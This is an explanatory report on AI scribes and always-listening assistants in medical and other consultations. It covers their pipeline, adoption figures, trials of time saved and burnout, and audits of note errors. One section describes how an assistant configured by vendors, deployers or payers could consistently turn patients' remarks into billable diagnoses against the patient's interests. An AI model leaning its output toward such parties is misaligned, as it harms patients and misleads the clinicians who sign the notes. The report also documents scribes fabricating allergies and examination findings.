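# Alignment of always-listening AI assistants in professional consultations

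## What is an always-listening assistant, and how does it work?

A listening assistant is an AI system that hears a consultation between a practitioner, such as a doctor, nurse, lawyer, counsellor or therapist, and a client (in medicine, a patient). It produces a record of the conversation, advice about it, or both. The simplest kind, the AI scribe, only drafts the record.

Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, found that overlapping products go by several names, including "digital scribe" and "ambient AI scribe", and that there is no agreed way to classify them. AI has helped with medical paperwork for about twenty years, mostly by turning dictation into text. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of writing, can now turn a rambling conversation into an orderly note. Clinicians' workload helps explain the demand. American clinicians work 57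 hours a week on average and spend seven of them on administration, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress.

### From microphone to signed record

In a hypothetical but ordinary visit, a 61-year-old woman sees her doctor about a painful knee, and her son sits in. The doctor asks them for permission to record, they agree, and the doctor starts an app on a phone lying on the desk.

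The phone picks up the voices and usually sends the audio to the vendor, the company that makes the assistant. The microphone picks up only sound, so if the doctor bends the patient's knee and the patient winces, the finding doesn't reach the note unless somebody says it aloud.

Speech recognition software then turns the audio into text. Background noise, two people talking at once or an accent the software handles badly can cause it to transcribe "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams".

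Next the system separates the voices and labels each line of the transcript with its speaker. Engineers call this diarisation. Suppose the son says that ibuprofen once gave him an ulcer. If the software attributes the remark to his mother, her record will wrongly show a past ulcer, and the next doctor may refuse her the drug.

A language model then drafts the note from the labelled transcript and instructions about layout. Medical notes tend to follow a fixed order: what the patient reported, what the doctor found, what the doctor thinks is wrong and what happens next. The model has to reduce twenty minutes of talk to a page, so it leaves out most of the words. If it leaves out something relevant that was said, such as the patient's stomach trouble, the error is called an omission. It can also add something that nobody said or did, which is called a fabrication, such as reporting a normal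 hip examination when the doctor never touched the hip. Leung and colleagues cite studies that found both kinds of error.

The model works from the transcript and can't check it against what happened in the room, so it can also hide mistakes made in the earlier steps. A wrong word that often looks odd in a raw transcript reads like a fact once it is in a finished sentence under the right heading.

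The draft appears on the doctor's screen, and the doctor corrects and signs it. In nearly every account of how these systems should work, this sign-off is the main safeguard, and it depends on a tired person reading closely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out, can weaken this safeguard. Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications, because a careful reader may notice a fabrication on the page, but the doctor can only notice that the stomach trouble is missing by remembering it.

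Finally, the signed note enters the patient's record. Vendors differ in how they handle the recording and the transcript, according to GAO, and some tools keep neither. If the vendor keeps the audio, a security breach can expose the whole conversation, including what the note left out, but if the audio is deleted, nobody can later compare the note with what people said. GAO cites missing recordings as one reason health care providers may struggle to assess the tools' accuracy themselves, and it reports few independent studies.

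### Drafting, proposing and advising

Drafting a note, which is all the software has done so far, is the first of three levels of involvement. The best-known products began at this level. Abridge, an American company that sells to hospitals, started with software that wrote up the visit afterwards. Lawyers can buy meeting notetakers that follow much the same steps as the software in the knee visit, without the medical layout. 2Civility, the website of the Illinois Supreme Court Commission on Professionalism, describes tools that capture a client conversation word for word, use voice recognition to identify who said what, and produce a summary within seconds.

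At the second level, the software also uses the record after the meeting to propose items such as a referral letter, an order for an X-ray, a request for the insurer's approval, or a billing code. Codes matter most in the United States, where a medical coder reads the note and assigns standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the doctor's services, and the codes go on the insurance claim. According to GAO, tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review are already widespread. Newer tools can read the record and assign the codes on their own, which could make coders faster or replace them.

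The third level is the live suggestion, advice that the practitioner sees or hears during the consultation. In the knee visit, it might be a prompt to ask about stomach trouble before recommending ibuprofen. Abridge expanded into live suggestions in June 2026. *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product that now covers all three levels. It summarises the patient's chart before the visit, supports clinical decisions during it and generates billing codes in real time. The article is decent evidence of what Abridge sells, but it stays close to the company's announcement and so is poor evidence of how well the product works.

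When a human can still catch a mistake depends on the assistant's level. An error in a draft note does no harm until someone signs the note, and if the hospital still employs coders, they can correct a wrong medical code. But a live suggestion can immediately change which question the doctor asks next, and therefore what the patient says and what there is to write down. When the doctor signs off, they are checking a record of a conversation that the software has already helped steer, and even a perfectly accurate note won't show whether the software's advice was good.

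Another scale, which Leung and colleagues take from earlier work by Enrico Coiera and co-workers, measures how much of the paperwork humans still do. In the first stage, people lead the work with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, they share it with software that turns conversations into summaries. In the third, they handle only the exceptions. In 2025, Leung and colleagues saw health care organisations moving firmly into the second stage. Coding without a human coder, which GAO described in 2026, already belongs to the third.

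### When is it listening?

Most current "always-listening" assistants listen only after someone starts them on a phone or computer, which has to be done for each visit. Once running, they need no attention. GAO explains that the industry calls them "ambient" because they can run in the background during a visit.

A hospital can instead fit microphones in the consulting room, or the practitioner can wear a device, such as a badge, through the working day. Leung and colleagues anticipate "intelligent clinical environments" that would gather information from many sources and add it to the record. These would resemble the fitted room much more than the phone on the desk.

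A doctor who forgets to start the app has no recording and must write the note by hand, whereas one who forgets about a badge may end up with an unintended recording, perhaps of a colleague asking about another patient in the corridor, or of the son staying behind to say what he would not say in front of his mother. Starting an app also creates a natural moment to ask permission. Even so, GAO warns that patients may not always know they are being recorded, and laws on who must consent vary by place.

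### Whose assistant is it?

The knee visit involves a patient, a doctor and at least four other parties with a stake in the record. The patient wants her knee to stop hurting and may want some of what she says kept out of the file. The doctor wants to go home on time, with a note that will stand up if questioned. The son is a third party, meaning anyone else the microphone picks up or the speakers talk about, and his words may well end up in a record he has no right to see. The deployer is the hospital, firm or practice that buys and configures the assistant, and it is concerned about income and legal exposure. The payer, an insurer or a government programme, wants the claim to be correct and preferably small. The vendor needs the deployer to renew the contract.

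A principal is a person or body whose wishes or interests an assistant's makers built it to serve. Alignment here means how far the assistant's behaviour fits the interests and informed wishes of those it ought to serve, which can conflict. If the assistant had only one principal, alignment would be simpler, because it would depend only on how far the assistant did what that principal wanted or what was good for them.

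The word "ought" matters in that definition because an assistant can follow its deployer's settings exactly and still be badly aligned, if those settings work against the patient. "Informed" matters too, because a patient who doesn't know about the recording has no informed wish about it. The definition includes both interests and wishes because they can conflict. For example, a man may want his drinking left out of the note, although it is in his interest for the anaesthetist to read about it before his operation.

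Suppose the patient mentions, as she gets up to leave, that she has hardly slept since her husband died. Her son adds that she has been drinking. The doctor says something kind and the visit ends. What should the assistant's draft contain?

The assistant could leave both remarks out, which the patient might prefer, as might a doctor who wants a short note about her knee. The next doctor would then not know about either remark. It could record them in plain words and say who made each one, which would help the next doctor but also put the son's opinion of his mother in her file. Or it could record them while a coding tool proposes two new diagnoses, one for the sleep and one for the alcohol. The deployer may then earn more from the visit. GAO expects that AI scribes and coding tools could raise health spending for insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers if they capture more diagnoses and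 services than older methods did. The patient would also leave with an alcohol diagnosis, which she may first learn about from an insurer.

Accurate records can still serve different people's purposes. The short draft and the plain one can both be faithful to the conversation, and even the proposed diagnoses start from things people really said. An assistant that served the patient well would at least show the doctor the remarks and let the doctor decide what to do with them, rather than leave the decision to a default setting that neither doctor nor patient had chosen.

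A single note is therefore enough to reveal an error such as a misheard dose, which benefits nobody, while misalignment appears as a consistent bias across many notes. If an assistant turns ambiguous remarks into billable diagnoses thousands of times, and seldom drafts a question for the patient instead, then somebody's interest is shaping the drafts, whether or not anyone planned it.

Such a lean can come from the vendor, which chooses the model and writes its instructions, from the deployer, which picks the templates and decides which features to switch on, or from the payer, which sets the rules about what a claim must document. According to Pennic, Abridge is working with the insurers Aetna and Cigna to tie documentation, coding and claims to the bedside conversation. This may well prevent some of the long disputes over rejected claims, but it also brings the payer closer to the design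 of a product in which the patient has no comparable say.

### How many practitioners use one?

Most of the published surveys count something broader than listening assistants, so the figures need reading with the questionnaire in hand.

GAO reports that the share of clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered only physicians. In January and February 2026, 1,342 physicians answered a question about which of seventeen listed uses of AI they had brought into their practice, and 28% ticked "documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes". That item covers doctors who paste typed notes into a chatbot as well as those who use an AI scribe. A separate item covered discharge instructions, care plans and progress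 notes, and 30% ticked it, up from 20%. Some users of AI scribes may have ticked only that second item. The 28% figure is therefore a rough guide to the use of AI scribes and could be too high or too low.

In its summary of the same survey, the association gives a much larger number, 81%, as the share of physicians who use AI at work. That includes 72% who reported at least one use and another 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. More growth looks likely. Among physicians who thought AI documentation relevant to their work, 61% either had it or expected to have it by the end of 2026.

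Later industry figures measure the use of always-listening assistants even less directly. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI every day. That includes uses such as searching the medical literature, which don't require an assistant to listen to the visit. Sales figures have a different weakness, because they count a health system as one customer however many of its doctors use the product. More than 190 organisations had bought Doximity's AI suite by November 2026, up from 165 a quarter earlier, according to *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026). According to Pennic, Abridge is in more than 300 health systems and handles over 100 million conversations a year.

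Lawyers have taken up AI quickly, but surveys provide almost no information about its use in client meetings. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covers a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am in autumn 2025. It found that 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year before. The article lists eleven uses of those tools and twelve of specialist legal tools, but none is recording or transcribing meetings. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of lawyers at firms said they use AI at least weekly, most commonly for research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys’ AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) puts AI use among Texas attorneys at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier, again with legal research as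 the top use. Any of these totals could include lawyers who leave a notetaker running in video calls with clients.

The closest figure for counselling and therapy comes from psychiatrists. More than 2,000 of them in the United States and Canada answered the survey behind the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026). Of these, 20% said they use AI for clinical note-taking, while 40% had not used AI in their practice at all. (The association corrected these numbers in June, so older reports give different ones.) Note-taking is closer to the work of an AI scribe than anything in the legal surveys, but the figure does not distinguish software that listens to the session from software that edits notes afterwards.

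*Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) reports a national survey from early 2026. Of the 990 psychologists and students who answered the question, 30.5% used generative AI professionally every day or every week, while more than a third of respondents had never used it in their work. Those who used it did so mostly to look things up and check facts.

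## Do AI-written notes save practitioners time and reduce burnout?

Hospitals buy AI scribes mainly to cut paperwork and the exhaustion that comes with it. In the better studies, practitioners with a scribe spend up to about 10% less time on notes and report feeling less worn out, but their evening work has hardly changed.

### Two randomised trials

The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of AI scribes in late 2025. Access to the tool was assigned at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

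Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, divided 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA Health into three groups for two months. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got Nabla, and a control group worked as usual. Compared with the control group, physicians with Nabla cut their time spent on notes by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fits the data) of 1.8% to 17.2%. Physicians with DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

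The saving looks smaller when measured in seconds. According to the UCLA Health press release *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average note in the Nabla group took 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. But the control group, which had no new software, also got 18 seconds faster. That leaves a saving of about 23 seconds a note, or under eight minutes over a day of twenty patients.

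Low use may be part of the reason. Physicians turned on Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, so the averages presumably include many notes they wrote without a scribe. Using the scribe at every visit would not necessarily save three times as much, because physicians chose which visits to record and may have picked the ones where it helped most. The trial also provides only weak evidence for preferring Nabla. The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports a direct comparison in which Nabla was 7.8% ahead of DAX, but the confidence interval extended almost to zero.

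Both products did about equally well on burnout. On the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, physicians using DAX improved by 2.83 points relative to the control group, and those using Nabla improved by 2.69. UCLA Health describes this as roughly a 7% improvement. Lukac and colleagues call for larger trials to confirm the result, since burnout was a secondary outcome.

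The other trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, tested the Abridge scribe, which every participant eventually received. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that their team split 66 practitioners, mostly physicians, into waves of 22, 21 and 23. The waves started using the scribe in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of the 24-week trial, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Practitioners who were still waiting served as the comparison for those who had started.

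Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scores for work exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion dropped from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which would have been statistically significant under the usual threshold but not under the stricter one the team had set for each of its two main outcomes because there were two.

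Practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. After-hours work fell by half an hour a day, but that result depends on a few extreme days. When the researchers dropped the top 3% of daily observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The time saved on notes held up in a similar check.

The Wisconsin trial found a saving of 22 minutes, compared with eight in the UCLA trial. The two trials measured time differently and tested different products, but heavier use in Wisconsin probably also contributed to the difference. Median use there was 71%, and the trial admitted only practitioners who were willing to use the software and had completed training on it.

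Practitioners in both trials knew whether they had a scribe. This hardly matters for time, which the record system logs automatically, but it matters for burnout, which practitioners report themselves. Those who volunteered hoping for a scribe but were assigned to the control group had a reason to feel worse about work. Some of the improvement in burnout could therefore reflect their disappointment and the enthusiasm of those who got a scribe.

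*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised trial, in which 160 clinicians tried two products in turn. Burnout fell with both, and one product saved about three minutes a day more than the other. Work outside scheduled hours, which American doctors call "pajama time", was largely unaffected. Because nobody in the trial went without a scribe, it can show which product did better but not how much either of them helped.

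### Five health systems

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of time savings, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres. Of these, 1,809 gained access to an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The study was not randomised, and at four of the five centres eligible clinicians chose whether to have a scribe.

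The researchers used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in working time among colleagues without a scribe from the change among adopters over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busy winter, but the researchers had to assume that without the scribe, both groups' working time would have changed by the same amount.

Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 10% less. Their total time in the record system fell by slightly less, 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the saved time for other work in the record, such as answering patients' messages or checking test results. After-hours work fell by about three minutes, which was not statistically significant.

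The raw figures show why a comparison group matters. Adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours, or about seven minutes, while their colleagues' time rose by about as much. Roughly half of the apparent benefit therefore came from avoiding that increase, which a study of adopters alone would have missed. At UCLA, a study of the Nabla group alone would have overstated the benefit by attributing all 41 seconds to the software, because the control group also got faster without it.

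Savings varied a lot between groups. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes on documentation and surgical specialists saved 7.0. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, but only about a third of adopters used it that much. The software probably suits these frequent users best, so a reluctant colleague who was told to use it more might not save as much.

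Clinicians may spend some of the saved time seeing more patients. Adopters in the five systems had about half a visit more a week. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) estimated a larger rise of five or six visits a month at a single network that uses Abridge. If a hospital fills all the saved time with appointments, clinicians could lose whatever relief the scribe gave them.

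### Why before-and-after studies are weaker evidence

Much of the enthusiasm for AI scribes comes from studies that surveyed the same people before and after they started using one. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after clinicians at six American health systems had used Abridge for 30 days. That is a large drop for one month, but the study had no comparison group. People tend to volunteer for help when their paperwork is at its worst, so some would have felt better a month later anyway.

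Of the 451 people who took part, 272 completed both surveys, and the burnout figure is based on 186 people. Clinicians who disliked the software may have been less likely to complete the second survey. Abridge sent out the surveys for five of the six health systems, the answers were not anonymous, and the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". However, the researchers who did the statistics took no money from the company and had registered their plan in advance.

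The 13-point drop is still plausible. High exhaustion fell even more in the Wisconsin trial, although the two teams used different questionnaires, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Unlike Olson and colleagues, the Wisconsin team had a comparison group of similar people who were still waiting for the scribe.

Studies in narrower settings also tend to report larger time savings. Rotenstein and colleagues cite one study at a single health system in which time in notes fell by 20.4% per appointment and after-hours work by 30.0%. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work fell by "up to 16.6%", which is the best result rather than the typical one. The largest saving was in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits in which providers cut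 their documentation time by 69.1%. None of the larger studies of working clinics found a saving close to that.

Comparisons between visits can be biased because doctors choose when to turn the scribe on. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,344 emergency visits, and physicians used a scribe in 18.2% of them. They used it more often for younger patients, less urgent problems and video consultations, which might have needed less documentation time anyway. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found a saving of 73 seconds per patient during the shift, but nine extra seconds of documentation after it. They found little difference in tasks that the scribe should not affect, such as entering orders, which makes it less likely that easy cases explain the whole saving.

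Whether an AI scribe saves time also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, describes one emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients when they had an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they had a human one. It could become common for AI scribes to replace human ones. Afshar and Baumann report that after their trial, as UW Health rolled out the software, the number of its practitioners with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35. That saved the hospital money, but some of those practitioners may now spend longer on their notes than before.

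Meta-analyses have not settled whether AI-written notes save time or reduce burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found that the likely range of results in a new setting includes no improvement in burnout. It also rated the evidence for savings in documentation time as low in certainty. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, cites a different meta-analysis, which found a moderate reduction in documentation workload across 14 studies but judged most of the research to be low quality. A hospital considering an AI scribe would do better to run its own comparison, with a waiting-list group, than to budget for the average result.

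### Feeling faster and being faster

Practitioners are poor judges of how much time a scribe saves them. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared survey answers from 252 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, with times logged by the record system. Of these physicians, 86.5% believed that the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Average time did fall, but the physicians who felt they had saved the most time were not reliably those who had. A physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of answering that the scribe "significantly" reduced it, compared with 42.5% for one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour. Physicians who had previously been slow at writing notes accounted for most of the actual savings.

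The UCLA trial also suggests that saved time alone does not explain the relief from burnout. Physicians with DAX had no detectable time savings, yet their burnout scores improved as much as those of physicians with Nabla. If the relief came only from saved time, the DAX group should have improved less. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest time savings are unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout found in earlier research.

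One explanation is that the scribe makes the work less tiring without making it much shorter. A doctor who writes up visits from memory has to remember the details while listening, and may have to remember several visits until the end of the clinic. Correcting a draft may take nearly as long as writing a note but require less concentration. In the study by Olson and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of the mental effort of note-writing fell from 7.1 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale, a much bigger change than in their burnout scores. The other explanation is that clinicians who wanted a scribe were pleased to get one and so gave better ratings. Both are probably partly true, and the existing trials can't separate them.

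An AI scribe that saves only a few minutes may still be worth using if a hospital wants its staff to be less exhausted. But the hospital shouldn't add appointments just because its doctors feel they now have time for them.

### What patients noticed

Patients might benefit even if the doctor's day is no shorter, because a doctor who isn't typing can look at them. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) tested this at Singapore General Hospital, where trained observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation, up from 69.6%, and their documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes. Consultations did not get significantly shorter, so the clinicians seem to have given patients the attention they no longer needed for documentation.

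The study observed only nine clinicians, all of them experienced users of a tool the hospital had built itself, and they knew someone was watching. The researchers surveyed only patients whose consultation had included the scribe. Of the 39 who answered, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none said the technology made them uncomfortable. Patients are often polite about their doctors, so these answers are hard to interpret without a comparison group of patients seen without the scribe.

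The Wisconsin team interviewed patients at greater length. The patients described clinicians as more attentive, explanations as clearer and notes as easier to read. But of the 856 people invited, 54 expressed interest and 20 took part. People who agree to a video interview about AI in medicine are unlikely to be typical patients.

Few patients refuse the software. At UCLA fewer than 10% declined, and in Wisconsin only 22 patients declined in the whole trial. Patients who agree to be recorded may still withhold something because of the recording, and refusal counts don't measure that.

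### What the evaluations left out

Ekstrom, a doctor in Singapore, examined what researchers measured in six published evaluations of AI scribes in everyday use, including the one by Olson and colleagues. Five measured both efficiency and practitioners' satisfaction. None used a validated questionnaire or a structured analysis of the conversation to assess how well doctor and patient communicated, and three relied on impressions instead. None tracked the scribes' effect on practitioners' reasoning over time, broke down results by patients' language or background, or systematically compared AI-drafted notes with human ones to see whether the AI drafts preserved the patient's story.

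This small, hand-picked sample leaves out both NEJM AI trials and the five-system study. The Wisconsin team had thousands of notes scored for quality, so the gap is a little narrower than the six evaluations suggest. Ekstrom also worked without a second reviewer, and the review contains at least one error. It lists the vendors in the study by Olson and colleagues as mixed, but all six health systems used Abridge. Ekstrom also points out that hospitals may have measured some of these things without publishing the results.

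Still, the missing measurements could change how a scribe is judged. Ekstrom suggests that a doctor might offer fewer words of sympathy once they know that the software is writing the note, because sympathy doesn't usually belong in one. Or a doctor freed from typing might listen better. Patients can tell which of these is happening, even though measuring eye contact can't show it. Ekstrom recommends a 14-item questionnaire for patients to rate how their doctor communicated or, for hospitals with less money, one extra question on the surveys they already send out.

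Trainees are a separate concern because writing notes helps them learn to turn a patient's account into a diagnosis. The study by Rotenstein and colleagues included only 37 trainee doctors with a scribe. They appeared to save more than an hour and a half of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, but nobody tested whether they learned less as a result. Ekstrom proposes following trainees throughout their training, with and without scribes, and periodically testing their reasoning with the software switched off.

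Language may be the most urgent gap, since hospitals are already using scribes with patients whom the studies barely included. In the Wisconsin trial, 98.1% of visits were with patients who preferred English. Ekstrom notes that a consultation in Singapore can switch languages mid-sentence while two or three relatives join in. Speech recognition makes more errors with some accents and dialects, and correcting them takes up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save. Doctors whose patients mostly speak other languages could therefore gain the least from a scribe, and Ekstrom wants researchers to include extra visits with interpreters to test this.

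## How accurate are the notes, and does the practitioner's check catch the errors?

AI-drafted notes often contain errors, and a few of those errors could seriously harm a patient. Practitioners correct many drafts before signing them, but researchers have not yet measured how many errors remain in the signed notes.

### Four kinds of error

In most audits, omissions are the most common error. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to check AI-drafted notes of their own visits. One draft left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Weight loss and fatigue can be early signs of serious illness, and the next doctor could have missed them.

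Some fabrications are as minor as an invented date, but others are dangerous. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, reports a dangerous one from a consultation about chest pain. The patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the draft note listed an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

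The software can also attribute words to the wrong speaker or a fact to the wrong person. One of the Davis drafts presented the clinician's comment about a side effect as something the patient had said. Another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

The software can also record a plan that the practitioner has taken back. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. Anyone who checked the note by searching the transcript for the splint would find it mentioned. All the examples of this error came from that one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is. The audit found more cases of the software recording a future plan as already done. One patient still had to arrange an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but the note recorded it as done at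 the clinic that day.

How easy an error is to catch depends partly on how odd it looks. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by cardiologists who use a scribe in Dutch, reports that the scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun", which any doctor would notice. But when a scribe in the Fox audit replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, the mistake looked like an ordinary entry in a medication list.

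### An audit of three products

Fox and colleagues used existing consultations instead of live ones so that they could test the three products on identical material. Of the 142 consultations, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and 40 were scenarios they wrote themselves. Two products listened to replayed audio. The third received transcripts and wrote each note in two layouts, so the audit covers 565 notes.

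AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error on each of eleven passes and for any other errors on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of those 5,898 with the full transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if they could find any defensible reason to. After a third model settled their disagreements, 618 candidates remained.

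Those 618 include duplicates, because several passes could find the same error. Fox and colleagues put the number of distinct errors at about 265, although another way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529. Counting the notes that contain errors avoids this problem. Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one verified error (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21.3% for the product that received transcripts and just over 40% for each of the two that worked from audio.

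Errors about allergies and medication were the largest group, and invented names and sexes were the next largest. When one patient's name was inaudible, the draft gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The models graded about three quarters of the verified errors as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or safety. That proportion doesn't apply to scribe errors in general, because earlier steps had already removed most of the minor ones.

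Two of the three products drafted notes that reported physical examination findings from telephone consultations, where no examination could have happened. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but can't, yet the draft has a physical examination section describing the rash. The software had put the patient's description in the section for the doctor's observations. A doctor reading the note later would probably trust it more than a patient's description over the phone. Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations, but they couldn't calculate a rate because they didn't know how many of the 142 consultations were remote.

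Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had verified. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. However, they also accepted as errors all 13 rejected candidates mixed into the samples. Either the models had rejected many real errors, or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

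The 31.3% figure may not match what a hospital would see. None of the products had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the rate fell to 24.8%. The study also included no live consultations, which tend to be longer and messier. The figure also depends on the mix of material, since the rate was 43.4% for the British recordings but below 20% for the scenarios the team wrote.

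The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They didn't use Composo's products in the audit. Outsiders can check much of the work because the researchers published their instructions to the models and the evidence for all 618 findings. But they withheld the notes and the names of the scribes, so outsiders can't tell which scribe did best.

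### Why published error rates are hard to compare

For the audit's second result, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 candidate errors, under a more lenient instruction. It had to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

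| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, and almost every note was then judged to contain an error. The choice of model had a smaller effect. None of these figures is the true error rate, since the strict ones count errors that are hard to dispute and the lenient one is closer to what a careful editor would want to change.

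A vendor that reports errors in 5% of its notes may have a better product than one that reports 30%, or it may have a more forgiving reviewer. The choice of reviewer also affects the mix of errors reported. In earlier audits cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in theirs. The three products didn't necessarily leave less out, because the models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. It is easier to show that a statement has no support in the transcript than that a missing detail belonged in the note. The models also rejected some suspected omissions because the missing fact appeared in another section.

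Audits also count different things, such as errors per consultation, faulty sentences or faulty notes. Fox and colleagues used the same unit as Taylor and colleagues and found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. The methods differed so much that the agreement could be a coincidence.

A hospital choosing between products would learn more by auditing them all the same way than by comparing the vendors' own figures. Fox and colleagues spent only about $530 on AI model fees to check the 565 notes. The hospital would need permission to send patients' conversations to the companies that run those models.

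### Do people write better notes?

Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes to compare with the AI drafts. Ashok Reddy and colleagues made that comparison for the US Veterans Health Administration. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to eleven AI scribes and eighteen clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher for every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

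The gap between human and AI notes varied widely. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that for a back pain visit recorded with background noise, human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. The scores were 42.2 and 34.8 for a chest pain visit, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure visit. The article lists no significant difference for the other two visits. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* adds that both the clinician and the patient wore masks in the chest pain recording. Poor sound probably accounts for much, but not all, of the AI scribes' disadvantage.

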